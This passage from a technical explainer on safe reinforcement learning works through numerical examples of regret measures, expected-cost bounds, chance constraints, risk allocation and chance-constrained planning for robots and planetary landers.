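Weak regret lets slack in one episode cancel a violation in another, while strong regret counts only the violations. After 1,000 episodes of the cycle above, the weak regret is 0 and the strong regret is 9,000. Both papers by Müller and colleagues also define weak and strong regret for the reward, and the weak version allows the same cancellation.

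Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of episodes, K, so that its average per episode approaches zero. Sublinear strong regret means that large violations become rare, which sublinear weak regret does not guarantee. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) note in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that if strong regret grows like √K, the number of episodes with a violation of at least ε grows no faster than √K/ε. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a million episodes would include at most about 1,000 with an expected cost more than 1 over budget.

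Methods based on linear programs already had sublinear strong regret, but they can require a lot of computation for large problems. Efroni and colleagues asked in 2020 whether Lagrangian methods could also achieve it. The 2023 paper gave a partial answer with an algorithm whose strong regret grows like √K, up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm adds a penalty on the square of the violation, which reduces the oscillation. Engineers must supply a policy they know is strictly within the limits and a lower bound on its margin. The agent repeats this policy at first to learn about its environment. For a race car, the paper suggests driving as slowly as necessary to stay on the track.

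Müller and colleagues (2024) removed the need to know a safe policy in advance, although one must exist. Their algorithm adds a small bonus for randomness in the policy and a small penalty for a large multiplier. For the one-choice robot, the bonus would make the best p fall gradually as λ rises instead of jumping from 1 to 0, so p and λ can both converge. They prove that the latest policy converges to the optimum when the expected rewards and costs are known exactly and the added terms are suitably small. When the agent has to learn the expected rewards and costs, the strong regret is still sublinear. The theorems cover problems with finitely many states and actions and a fixed number of steps, so they do not apply directly to neural networks. In simple test environments, the strong regret was sublinear with the added terms but not without them.

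Even strong regret uses the expected cost of each policy. If the one-choice robot takes the risky action with probability 0.1 in every episode, its strong regret is zero, but a tenth of its runs still cost 100, the same fraction as in the oscillating cycle. A stable policy helps more when each run has many decisions. In the ten-decision example, a robot that oscillates between the two deterministic policies has a cost of 100 in a tenth of its runs. If it instead randomizes separately at every decision, the average cost of its worst tenth of runs falls to 28.5.

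### Requiring a deterministic policy

Engineers may prefer to avoid random policies. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random, and argues that deterministic policies are more predictable. According to the 2020 blog post, a random decision is also hard to justify to the person it affects. Recording the random numbers makes the decision reproducible but doesn't explain why this person received the worse outcome.

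The difficulty is computational. Suppose a delivery robot passes three shortcuts in every run and has a budget of 5.

| Shortcut | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 2 |
| C | 12 | 3 |

The best randomized policy always takes A and B, and takes C with probability 2/3, for an expected reward of 24. The best deterministic policy takes B and C, for a reward of 22. Finding the best deterministic policy is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a limit. The number of possible combinations doubles with each added shortcut, from 8 with three shortcuts to more than 10¹⁵ with 50.

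The knapsack problem is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe none exists. McMahan reports that finding an optimal deterministic policy is NP-hard under expected-cost, chance, almost-sure and anytime constraints. Anytime constraints apply the budget at every moment of a run.

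Finding even one deterministic policy that satisfies two expected-cost limits can be hard. The blog post proves this with a map of N locations joined by one-way roads. The robot chooses one exit from each location and earns a reward of 1 whenever it leaves the start, with a discount factor of 1/2. If it returns every k steps, its total reward is 1/(1 − 2⁻ᵏ). An upper and a lower limit on this total can force k to equal N. A deterministic robot that returns after exactly N steps must visit every location once, because if it reached another location twice before returning, it would repeat that loop forever. Deciding whether such a tour exists is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is also well known to be hard.

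McMahan shows that approximate solutions are much easier to find. His algorithm reverses the problem and looks for the lowest-cost policy that earns a required amount of reward. At each step, the agent tracks the reward it still has to earn and assigns a new target to each possible next state. The algorithm rounds these targets down to limit how many it has to consider. Lower targets are easier to meet, so the rounding may reduce the reward but never pushes the cost over the budget. If any deterministic policy satisfies the constraint, the algorithm returns one whose expected reward is within a chosen ε of the best possible.

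This guarantee requires

- known transition probabilities, with finite numbers of states and actions,
- a fixed number of steps in the main version,
- one constraint, whose cost the algorithm can calculate step by step and state by state,
- a largest reward that grows no faster than a polynomial in the problem's size.

A second version guarantees a fraction 1 − ε of the best reward and requires nonnegative rewards. Expected-cost, almost-sure and anytime constraints all qualify, but chance constraints and combinations of several of these constraints do not. Earlier work had shown that even approximation is hard for such combinations.

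A polynomial-time algorithm can still take very long to run. For H steps, S states and A actions, with rewards of at most 1 per step, the time bound for the first version grows like H⁷S⁵A/ε³. With 100 steps, 1,000 states, 5 actions and ε = 1, that expression equals 5 × 10²⁹. McMahan describes a faster rounding scheme but leaves open how much further the time could be reduced.

Under some stricter limits, randomized policies have no advantage over deterministic ones. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) proves that a deterministic optimal policy exists when the expected-cost limit applies at the start and again after every history the agent can reach.

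Under an ordinary expected-cost limit, even a deterministic policy can exceed the budget in some runs, because the environment itself is random. If the risky action has a cost of 100 only when a wheel slips, which happens in 10% of runs, its expected cost is 10 and the limit allows the robot to take it every time. McMahan's algorithm can instead compute a deterministic policy under an almost-sure limit, which would rule out the risky action.

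## When an expected-cost limit bounds the probability of failure

A limit on expected cost also restricts how often high costs can occur, because every high-cost run raises the mean. Simple inequalities turn the limit into a bound on the probability of failure, but the bound's usefulness depends on how the engineer assigns cost to failure.

### Markov's inequality

Suppose costs are never negative. If a fraction p of runs cost at least k, those runs alone add at least pk to the mean, and no other run can reduce it. Therefore pk ≤ E[C], or

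P(C ≥ k) ≤ E[C] / k.

If costs are nonnegative and the expected cost per run is at most 25, Markov's inequality guarantees that at most 25% of runs can cost 100 or more, and at most 0.25% can cost 10,000 or more. The engineer doesn't need to know anything about the robot or its environment beyond this limit on the mean.

The mean alone cannot give a tighter bound. A policy that costs 100 in a quarter of runs and nothing otherwise has a mean cost of exactly 25. Policies 2 and 3 from the first section, both with a mean cost of 10, also reach their bounds, which are 10% of runs at a cost of 100 and 0.1% at a cost of 10,000.

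The inequality is weak for costs just above the budget, since it allows 96% of runs to cost 26 or more. To use it to guarantee that at most 1% of runs go over 25, the engineer would have to cut the budget to 0.25. That would exclude policy 1, which costs 10 in every run and never goes over 25.

The inequality also requires the true mean, which engineers can only estimate from a finite number of runs, as Vignola and colleagues point out. If policy 3 happened not to crash in a batch of runs, the estimate would wrongly imply that it never crashes.

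### Negative costs

If costs can be negative, runs with negative costs can offset runs with high costs, and Markov's inequality no longer holds. Suppose a policy has a cost of 100 in half of its runs and −50 in the other half. The mean is 25, but twice as many runs have a cost of 100 as the inequality would allow. A policy with a cost of 100 in 90% of runs and −650 in the rest has the same mean. Negative costs arise when engineers give credit for cautious behavior, and some methods for training language models assign them to harmless answers. Wachi and colleagues mention in a footnote to their survey that the theory relies on positive costs.

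If the episode cost can never fall below −m, adding m to the cost of every run restores the bound:

P(C ≥ k) ≤ (E[C] + m) / (k + m).

With m = 50 the bound is 75/150, or 50%, and with m = 650 it is 90%. Both match the examples exactly.

Costs can also cancel within a single run. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, try to recognize safe states by their expected future cost. Suppose every unsafe state costs at least 1. If no cost is negative, any state with an expected total below 1 is safe. But if costs can be negative, those that follow an unsafe state can bring its total below 1. If V_min is the lowest expected total from any state and γ is the discount factor, an unsafe state has a total of at least 1 + γV_min, so only states with totals below that threshold are certain to be safe. If γ = 0.99 and a safe step can cost −0.1,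 V_min could be as low as −10, which lowers the threshold from 1 to −8.9.

### Counting unsafe steps

With an indicator cost, the charge of 1 per unsafe step used earlier, the episode cost is the number of unsafe steps, N. Any run with a failure has an N of at least 1, so Markov's inequality with k = 1 gives

P(any unsafe step) ≤ E[N].

E[N] also equals the sum of the probabilities of being unsafe at each step. In this form, the inequality is the union bound (Boole's inequality), and it holds regardless of how failures at different steps depend on each other. If a policy averages at most 0.01 unsafe steps per run, at least 99% of its runs have no failure. Wachi and colleagues credit Ono and colleagues with using this bound to replace a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of any failure during the run, with a limit on E[N].

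The bound is useless when the budget is 1 or more, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. The exact relationship is

P(any unsafe step) = E[N] / (average N in runs with at least one unsafe step).

Suppose runs last 1,000 steps, the budget is an average of 25 unsafe steps per run, and a run fails if it has any unsafe step. One robot spends 25 steps in hazards in every run. Another spends all 1,000 steps in a hazard in 2.5% of runs and avoids hazards in the rest. Both meet the budget, but their failure probabilities are 100% and 2.5%. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) object to cumulative limits in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* because a policy can meet one while violating safety in every run.

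A small expected-cost budget can be stricter than necessary. Suppose a robot enters a hazard in 0.1% of runs and stays there for 50 steps. Its expected number of unsafe steps, E[N], is 0.05, so the union bound gives a failure probability of up to 5%, fifty times the true value. If an engineer limited E[N] to 0.001 to keep the failure probability at or below 0.1%, this robot would be rejected even though it meets that target. To pass, it would have to enter hazards fifty times less often or leave them after one step.

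Power engineers have the same difficulty when several limits on an electricity grid must all hold at once with a given probability. They can split the permitted probability of exceeding a limit equally among the limits, but *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020) says the results are typically too conservative, particularly when few of the limits are ever exceeded or when some are always exceeded together. The robot's 50 unsafe steps also occur together. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) notes that the union bound is especially conservative over long runs.

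### Charging for a failure only once

If a run can incur the cost at most once, the union bound becomes an equality. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, Geibel and Wysotzki (2011) consider processes in which certain error states end the run, such as a temperature at which a chemical plant may explode. They add a final state that the agent enters after the run ends, with a cost of 1 for entering it from an error state and 0 for entering it from any other end state. Without discounting, the total cost is 1 in runs that reach an error state and 0 in all others, so the expected cost equals the probability of failure. A limit of 0.001 on the expected cost therefore keeps the probability of failure at or below 0.1%.

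Geibel and Wysotzki prefer limiting the probability of failure to giving a large negative reward for errors, because an engineer can't tell from the penalty how likely failure will be. They also consider it inappropriate to count an explosion as a loss of yield when people could die. They applied the method to a tank that feeds a distillation column. The tank's liquid level and concentrations had to stay within set ranges with a required probability, while the agent tried to keep the outflow steady.

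For the many robots that can continue after a failure, Schmid and colleagues add one bit to the state, which starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 at the first violation. Its expected value at the end equals the probability that the whole run was safe. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) adds a second bit that equals 1 only at the step of the first violation. The expected sum of this bit over the run is the probability of any failure, so an ordinary expected-cost limit on it is equivalent to the joint chance constraint. The robot that stays in a hazard for 50 steps now has an expected cost of 0.001 instead of 0.05.

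The disadvantage of counting only the first violation is that the limit does not encourage a robot to leave a hazard quickly, as it would if every unsafe step added to the cost. Schmid and colleagues found that when every safe action has a high task cost, the optimal policy may choose actions that are likely to violate safety.

*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) illustrates the incentive with a one-step problem. One action has zero cost and always leads to an unsafe outcome, and the other has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. If the required probability of safety were 25%, the lowest-cost policy would take the unsafe action in half of its runs. The paper proposes reweighting runs so that the agent can optimize performance over safe runs only. If harm keeps accumulating after the first failure, the engineer could also keep a separate limit on the number of unsafe steps.

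### A threshold for the fraction of time spent safe

Paternain and colleagues wanted the robot to stay in a safe set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. They had no straightforward way to optimize a policy for that probability, so they limited the average fraction of steps the robot spends in the safe set. If time runs from 0 to T, a run contains T + 1 states. The threshold they derived is

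average safe fraction ≥ 1 − δ/(T + 1).

A threshold of 1 − δ on the expected fraction of safe states would be too low to limit the probability of failure to δ. With 100 states per run and δ = 5%, a robot that is unsafe in five states of every run meets the 95% threshold even though every run fails. The stricter threshold of 99.95% limits the expected number of unsafe states per run to 0.05, so by the union bound the probability of failure is at most 5%.

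At least one policy must be able to meet this threshold. Paternain and colleagues prove that a policy meets it if it keeps the whole run safe with probability at least 1 − δ/(T + 1). In the example, that means a failure probability of at most 0.05%, one hundredth of the 5% the engineer asked for. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a policy that fails in 5% of runs also meets the threshold if each of those runs is unsafe for only one step.

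Chen and colleagues calculated how much reward the stricter threshold can cost. Let R_prob be the best expected reward under the probability constraint, and R_avg the best under the threshold of 1 − δ/(T + 1). Their theorem is

R_avg ≤ R_prob ≤ R_avg + λδT/(T + 1),

where λ is the optimal multiplier for the average-fraction constraint. The first inequality holds because every policy that meets the threshold also satisfies the probability constraint. For the second, Chen and colleagues loosen the threshold to 1 − δ. Every policy that satisfies the probability constraint meets this looser threshold, so the best reward under it is at least R_prob. The threshold has moved by δT/(T + 1), and each unit of loosening can add at most λ to the reward.

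The theorem assumes that the agent can represent every possible policy. For neural networks, the upper bound needs an extra error term, which a larger network can make small. Chen and colleagues note that the two problems coincide at δ = 0, but that λ depends on δ, so reducing δ does not always reduce the gap.

Suppose a shortcut earns an extra reward of 100 but leaves the robot unsafe for 50 of the run's 100 steps. With δ = 5%, the probability constraint allows the robot to take the shortcut in 5% of runs, for an expected extra reward of 5. The average-fraction constraint allows it in only 0.1% of runs, for an expected extra reward of 0.1. The actual loss is therefore 5 − 0.1 = 4.9, which is within the theorem's limit of 200 × 0.05 × 0.99 = 9.9 for λ = 200.

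The theorem's bound on the loss can also be far above the actual loss. If the shortcut is unsafe for only one step, both constraints allow it in 5% of runs, so the loss is zero. But λ is now 10,000 and the bound is 495, although no policy can earn more than 100.

### Experiments with both constraints

Chen and colleagues also derived a formula for how the probability of a safe run changes with the policy's parameters, which lets an agent train on that probability directly. They tested two versions, SPG-REINFORCE and SPG-Actor-Critic, and the second gives less noisy estimates.

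In the first task, a simulated agent had 20 steps to reach a goal in a square area with five obstacles. Chen and colleagues trained policies with a range of fixed penalties and evaluated them over 500 runs. For the same share of safe runs, policies trained on the probability generally earned more reward than those trained on the safe fraction. The same was true in the second task, which had 100 steps, one large obstacle and a simpler type of policy. The theorem's upper limit held in both tasks. It became tighter at higher safety levels in the first task but not noticeably in the second.

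The next task was Lunar Lander, in which a simulated spacecraft must land softly on a pad. Chen and colleagues required its speed to stay below 0.9 for the whole run of up to 1,000 steps in 95% of runs. They trained each method ten times and evaluated each policy over 200 runs.

| Training method | Runs that stayed below the speed limit |
|---|---|
| No constraint | 84.3% |
| Cumulative constraint | 89.0% |
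| Probability constraint, SPG-REINFORCE | 93.3% |
| Probability constraint, SPG-Actor-Critic | 95.3% |

SPG-Actor-Critic was the only method to reach the target on average, and its reward was close to that of the unconstrained method. The cumulative constraint and SPG-REINFORCE gave similar rewards.

In theory, every policy that meets the stricter threshold is safe in at least 95% of runs, but with the cumulative constraint, 11% of runs were unsafe. Over 1,000 steps, the threshold allows an average of at most about 0.05 unsafe steps per run, and a policy that is unsafe in 11% of runs averages at least 0.11. Either training failed to meet the threshold, or the experiment used a looser limit.

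Chen and colleagues then used the Safety Gym goal task, with the Car and a simpler robot called Point. They trained ten policies per method and evaluated each one five times.

| Training method | Point: reward | Point: safety | Car: reward | Car: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 14.79 | 80.59% | 17.65 | 79.88% |
| Cumulative constraint | 5.63 | 89.39% | 7.85 | 89.38% |
| Probability constraint, SPG-Actor-Critic | 6.76 | 94.30% | 14.62 | 99.06% |

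The probability constraint gave more reward and more safety than the cumulative one. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their theorem, but the theorem compares the best possible policies under each constraint. It explains why a stricter threshold may reduce reward, but not why one would also reduce safety. The learning algorithms also differed, which could account for much of the gap. The results varied widely too. For the Car under the cumulative constraint, the standard deviation was 7.42 for reward and almost 30 percentage points for safety.

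It is also unclear what the safety percentages measure. If each evaluation was a single run, each method had 50 runs, and its share of fully safe runs would have to be a multiple of 2%. The figures are more likely the share of safe steps, which is a weaker measure.

### Late failures and discounting

All of these bounds give every step the same weight, so discounting weakens them. With γ = 0.99, a cost at step 500 has a weight of 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. A robot that is certain to fail at step 500, and incurs a single cost of 1 for it, therefore has an expected discounted cost of about 0.007 and would meet a limit of 0.01. Curi and colleagues write that such a limit controls the discounted probability of a violation, and that violations can still occur.

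Paternain and colleagues relate discounting to runs of random length. A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect as a 1% chance of ending the run after each step. Such runs last 100 steps on average, and only about 0.7% of them reach step 500, so a failure at that step adds little to the expected cost.

If the robot has to stay safe up to time T, the engineer can lower the limit to compensate. Paternain and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the robot stays safe until T with probability at least 1 − δ if its expected discounted number of unsafe steps is at most δγᵀ. With δ = 5%, γ = 0.99 and T = 500, the limit is about 0.0003. The guarantee does not extend beyond T. For many systems no guarantee could last forever, because random disturbances will eventually push them out of the safe set.

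In an appendix, Mestres and colleagues give a conversion for runs of fixed length. Each unsafe state costs 1 − δ/(T + 1), each safe state costs −δ/(T + 1), and the expected total must be at most zero. Without discounting, the total is N − δ, where N is the number of unsafe states in the run, so the constraint is E[N] ≤ δ. The negative terms cause no problem here because they add up to −δ in every run.

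With discounting, the robot receives most of its allowance early in the run but pays less for late failures. Mestres and colleagues prove that the guarantee weakens to

P(any unsafe state) ≤ δκ, where κ = (1 + γ⁻¹ + γ⁻² + … + γ⁻ᵀ) / (T + 1).

For a run with 500 states and δ = 1%, the effect is as follows.

| Discount factor γ | κ | Guaranteed limit on the failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1% |
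| 0.9999 | 1.03 | 1.03% |
| 0.999 | 1.30 | 1.3% |
| 0.99 | 29.9 | 30% |

The limit in the last row can be reached. A robot can satisfy the constraint at γ = 0.99 and still fail in 29.9% of runs, provided it fails only in the last state.

Mestres and colleagues also give a simpler upper bound, δT(1 − γ)/(2γᵀ), on the amount added to δ. At γ = 0.999 the bound is 0.41 percentage points, compared with an exact value of 0.30. At γ = 0.99 the bound exceeds 100%, so it is useless.

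Dividing the allowance by κ restores the original 1% guarantee but makes the constraint more conservative. At γ = 0.99, if a robot's failures all came in the first state and lasted only one step, it would have to limit them to about 0.007% of runs.

The robot that spends 50 steps in a hazard in 0.1% of runs satisfies a probability limit of 0.1% but fails the converted constraint. This illustrates why Mestres and colleagues say that the two formulations are not equivalent.

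They still used the conversion to train their robots. Constraining the probability directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal was too sparse. Chen and colleagues did train on the probability directly, but in simpler simulated tasks.

Mestres and colleagues also smoothed the cost so that it rises gradually toward zero as the robot approaches the edge of the safe set, which gives the agent a warning before it fails. The guarantee still holds because the smoothed cost is never lower than the original.

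## Chance constraints per step and over a whole trajectory

An engineer who wants to limit the probability of failure directly can apply the limit to each time step or to the whole run. A per-step chance constraint requires

P(sₜ is unsafe) ≤ ε at every step t,

while a joint chance constraint requires

P(sₜ is unsafe at one or more steps) ≤ δ.

The gap between the risk per step and the risk over a whole trajectory grows with the length of the run. Suppose a robot has a 1% risk of failure at each of 100 steps, and failures at different steps are independent. It completes the run safely with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so it fails in about 63% of runs even though it satisfies a per-step limit of 1%.

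Control engineers use "joint" in several ways, so a joint safety level of 99% is ambiguous unless the steps it covers are stated. Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, cite papers that use it for all the limits at a single step, for all the steps of a mission, or for only the few steps that a controller plans ahead. They call the limit on the whole mission "mission-wide" to avoid confusion.

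Both constraints also apply only at the chosen time steps. *Chance-Constrained Control for Safe Spacecraft Autonomy* (2024) notes that violations may occur momentarily between them. For example, a robot moving at 1 meter per second with one time step per second could clip the corner of an obstacle between steps.

### Correlation between steps

Failures at different steps are rarely independent, because each state depends on the one before. A robot that has drifted close to a wall at one step is probably still close to it at the next. The table shows four robots that all have a 1% risk at each of 100 steps.

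| Pattern of failures | Runs with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| The same 1% of runs fail at every step | 1% |
| Failures last for a block of ten steps, and the ten blocks are independent | 9.6% |
| Every step is independent | 63% |
| No run fails at more than one step | 100% |

The per-step limit alone therefore leaves the joint probability anywhere between 1% and 100%. An engineer can rule out the last row by limiting the risk at the next step to 1% from every state the robot can reach. The robot then survives each step with probability at least 99%, given that it has survived so far, so the joint probability of failure is at most 63%, whatever the correlation.

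To guarantee at most a 1% chance of any violation over 100 steps, the union bound allows an average risk of 0.01% per step. If the steps are independent, the chance of at least one violation is then 0.995%, so the bound is nearly tight. It is conservative when unsafe steps cluster, as with the earlier robot that spends 50 steps in a hazard.

### Dividing the permitted risk

Risk allocation divides a joint limit δ into per-step limits δ₁, δ₂, …, δ_T that add up to at most δ. By the union bound, a plan that meets all of them also meets the joint limit. If M constraints apply at each of N steps, each constraint needs its own share at each step, which makes MN shares, as *Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) explains.

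The simplest choice is to split the allowed risk equally among the steps. Grosso, Ocampo-Martínez and colleagues do this in a controller for drinking-water networks, where future demand is uncertain. The drawback is that an equal split ignores how dangerous each step is. When a robot is navigating, for example, it allows as much risk at a step in an open field as at one in a narrow gap.

Suppose a robot passes a wall at step 1 and a door frame at step 2. At each step its sideways error has a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and it fails if it drifts into the obstacle on one side. The total permitted risk of 1% is split between the two steps. The smaller a step's share, the farther from the obstacle the robot must plan to be.

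| Risk at step 1 | Risk at step 2 | Margin at step 1 | Margin at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.58 standard deviations (25.8 cm) | 2.58 standard deviations (25.8 cm) |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.09 standard deviations (30.9 cm) | 2.37 standard deviations (23.7 cm) |

The unequal split lets the robot pass 2.1 cm closer to the door frame but makes it stay 5.1 cm farther from the wall. This is a bad trade if a centimeter matters equally at both steps, but the larger wall margin has no effect on the robot's path if it was going to stay 40 cm from the wall anyway.

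Ono and Williams, in *Iterative Risk Allocation*, gave a method for finding such trades automatically. An upper stage divides the risk, and a lower stage finds the best plan with the resulting margins. The procedure is:

1. Start with some division of the risk, such as an equal one.
2. Find the best plan that keeps the required margins.
3. Look for steps at which the plan stays farther from danger than its margin requires, and take back part of their unused risk.
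4. Share this risk among the steps at which the plan runs exactly along its margin, then return to step 2.

The old plan still satisfies the new margins, so each round finds a plan at least as good as the last. In the example, the robot's actual risk at 40 cm from the wall is about 0.003%, so almost all of the 0.5% allowance there is unused. Moving 0.4 percentage points of it to the door frame gives the second row of the table. Further rounds could shrink the door-frame margin to about 23.3 cm.

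The gain is larger over long runs. With 100 steps and a total risk of 1%, an equal split allows 0.01% per step, which requires a margin of 3.72 standard deviations. If only one step is near the constraint boundary and the others are far from it, nearly all the risk can go to that step, and its margin falls to about 2.33. Ono and Williams illustrate the trade-off between risk and reward with a race car, which can turn a corner faster on a more dangerous path but would gain little from a similar risk on a straight.

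Finding the best division is hard in general because the upper-stage problem is non-convex, so a method that makes small improvements can stop at a suboptimal solution. *Two-stage Optimization Approach to Robust Model Predictive Control* describes an iterative algorithm with only a small loss of performance and tests it on depth planning for an underwater vehicle.

The margins in the example also depend on the Gaussian assumption. When engineers know only the mean and variance of the disturbances, they can combine risk allocation with Cantelli's inequality, as *Stochastic model predictive control with joint chance constraints* does.

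### Chance-constrained dynamic programming

Space agencies already set requirements as probabilities of success. During the Mars Exploration Rovers mission, ground operators used a spacecraft's probability of landing safely to decide whether to correct its course before it entered the atmosphere. The threshold was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity. Ono, Pavone and colleagues (2014), in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, wanted spacecraft to manage such risks on board. When the Curiosity rover landed, a signal took 14 minutes to travel between Mars and Earth, twice as long as the landing itself.

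Their method uses the union-bound conversion described earlier and puts a price λ on each unsafe step. For a given λ, dynamic programming finds the best action in every state by working backward from the end of the run. The algorithm then calculates the "risk-to-go",

r(s) = (1 if s is unsafe, otherwise 0) + E[r(s′)],

where s′ is the next state. This is the expected number of unsafe steps from s onward, so r at the start is an upper limit on the probability of failure. If it exceeds δ, the algorithm raises λ, and if it is below δ, the algorithm lowers λ. A root-finding method narrows the range of possible prices, typically within 10 to 30 rounds, and the algorithm returns the policy for the upper end of the range, which always meets the limit. The spacecraft can store the finished policy as a table and look up its next action.

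The first test was a path-planning problem on a 100 × 100 grid with 50 time steps. On one map, a 10% limit on the probability of failure led to a path through a narrow gap between obstacles. Limits of 1% and 0.1% led to a path through a wider gap, and a limit of 0.01% led to a longer way around. On another map, Ono and colleagues compared the limit with the failure rate in 10,000 simulated runs.

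| Limit δ | Risk-to-go | Failures in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.70% | 805 |
| 1% | 0.95% | 81 |
| 0.1% | 0.09% | 6 |

The policies use most of the risk they are allowed, so the method is only moderately conservative here. The last comparison is imprecise because it is based on only six failures.

The Mars test used real terrain from East Margaritifer, with four million possible landing positions at each stage. The lander could correct its course three times, by up to 3,000, 20 and 6 meters, and each correction had a random error. The aim was to minimize the distance a rover would have to drive after landing to reach a given number of scientific targets.

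| Limit δ | Risk-to-go | Expected driving distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990% | 637.81 m |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.82 m |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.54 m |

Reducing the limit a hundredfold added less than 8 meters of driving. In the middle row, the lander uses only about a sixth of its permitted risk. As λ rises past about 800, the best aiming point jumps from one scientific target to another with fewer obstacles nearby, and the risk drops abruptly. No value of λ gives a risk of exactly 0.1%, for the same reason that the one-choice robot could not reach its budget with a deterministic policy.

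A third test, a lunar landing with a 10% limit, also let the planner choose the route to the Moon. Allowing routes of up to 100 days instead of 10 made a steeper approach possible, which made the landing position less uncertain and cut the expected driving distance from 676.5 to 648.5 meters. All three tests were simulations in which the planner was given the distributions of the disturbances.

Later work applies chance constraints to other missions. Kelly (2024) plans routes for a solar-powered rover near the Moon's south pole, where recurring faults may delay it. *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies for an Earth–Mars transfer and a rocket landing. The landing has a risk level of 5%, but this does not cover random departures from the cone-shaped descent corridor, because only the planned path is required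 to stay inside it.

### Calculating the probability of a safe run

The union bound is unnecessary if the probability of remaining safe can be calculated directly. Let V(s) be the probability that all later states are safe if the robot is now in state s and follows its policy. It is 1 for every safe state at the end of the run. At earlier steps,

V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where a is the policy's action and the sum includes only safe next states. Runs that enter an unsafe state drop out of the calculation, so a robot that stays in a hazard for 50 steps counts as one failure.

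Suppose a robot has two steps left. At the next step it fails with probability 2%, ends up beside an obstacle with probability 8%, and reaches open ground with probability 90%. From beside the obstacle it survives the last step with probability 90%, and from open ground it always survives. Its probability of remaining safe is

0.08 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 1 = 97.2%.

This calculation needs the transition probabilities and a value for every state, so it becomes impractical for large problems. Probabilistic barrier functions can bound the probability without computing it state by state. Reinforcement learning can instead use sampled runs to estimate how a change in the policy would affect the probability.

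Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2022), in *Policy Gradients for Probabilistic Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derived what they believed was the first explicit formula for this. Let π(aₜ | sₜ) be the probability of action aₜ in state sₜ, and let G be 1 if the whole run is safe and 0 otherwise. Then

∇P(safe run) = E[G × Σ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)],

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters and the sum covers all actions in the run. The probability of a run is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy's parameters, so the agent can estimate the gradient without knowing the transition probabilities.

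The formula resembles the standard gradient for expected reward, in which each action's term is multiplied by the reward from that step onward. Here the multiplier depends on the whole run, because a failure at step 3 makes the run unsafe whatever the agent does at step 50. The multiplier is zero for an unsafe run, so the agent learns nothing about safety from it. If only 1% of runs are safe early in training, the other 99% give no safety update.

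The later paper by Chen and colleagues reduces this problem with SPG-Actor-Critic, the more successful of the two methods described in the previous section. It replaces G at step t with

(1 if the run has been safe up to step t, otherwise 0) × P(safe from step t + 1 onward | sₜ, aₜ).

If a run fails at step 60, the steps before the failure can still contribute to the update. The agent has to estimate the second factor. In a navigation task, Chen and colleagues estimated it with a simple curve that had two learned parameters and rose with the distance to the nearest obstacle. Errors in the estimate can bias the gradient. Their variance theorem compares only the multipliers and leaves out ∇log π, so they describe the lower variance of the full gradient as an intuition. In five training runs on the navigation task, SPG-Actor-Critic converged faster and varied less.

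To enforce the limit, Chen and colleagues adjust a multiplier λ during training, as in the Lagrangian method. They prove that if training is long enough, the probability of a safe run, averaged over all the policies it produces, is at least 1 − δ. As with weak regret, safer policies in that average can offset less safe ones. The proof requires the agent to find a nearly optimal policy for each value of λ, but in the experiments the agent made one update before λ changed.

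### Risk already spent

Suppose a robot's probability of failure over a whole run is limited to 1%, and it takes a 0.6% risk in the first half. If it survives, the risk in the second half can be at most 0.4%/0.994, or about 0.402%. If the controller instead reset the limit to 1% at the halfway point, the total probability of failure could reach about 1.59%.

The 0.402% is an average over all the situations the robot may be in halfway through, so the policy can concentrate the risk in a few of them. Suppose that a corridor is blocked in 1% of runs and that the robot faces no risk in the others. At a blocked corridor, it can take a slow detour, which earns a reward of 1 with no risk, or squeeze past the top of a staircase, which earns a reward of 10 but then leads to a certain fall. A policy that always chooses the staircase fails in 1% of runs and meets the limit. It is also the optimal policy,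 although choosing a certain fall at a blocked corridor would seem reckless.

A renewed limit prevents this by requiring, at every state s the robot can reach,

P(any failure from now on | s) ≤ δ.

At a blocked corridor, the probability of failure must now be at most 1%, so a deterministic robot has to take the detour. The renewed limit also applies at the start, so it implies the original limit. The recursively constrained problems mentioned earlier apply the same idea to expected cost.

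A renewed limit can be impossible to meet. If the detour had a 2% risk, no policy starting from the blocked corridor would satisfy a 1% limit, so the robot would have to avoid any route on which it might meet a blocked corridor. The limit fixed at the start would allow the detour, because the total risk would be only 0.02%.

The number of steps that a renewed limit covers also matters. The following figures are for a 1% limit and a run of 100 steps.

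| Where the limit applies | What it covers | Largest possible failure probability for the run |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | The whole run | 1% |
| At every state | The rest of the run | 1% |
| At every state | The next ten steps | 9.6% |
| At every state | The next step | 63% |

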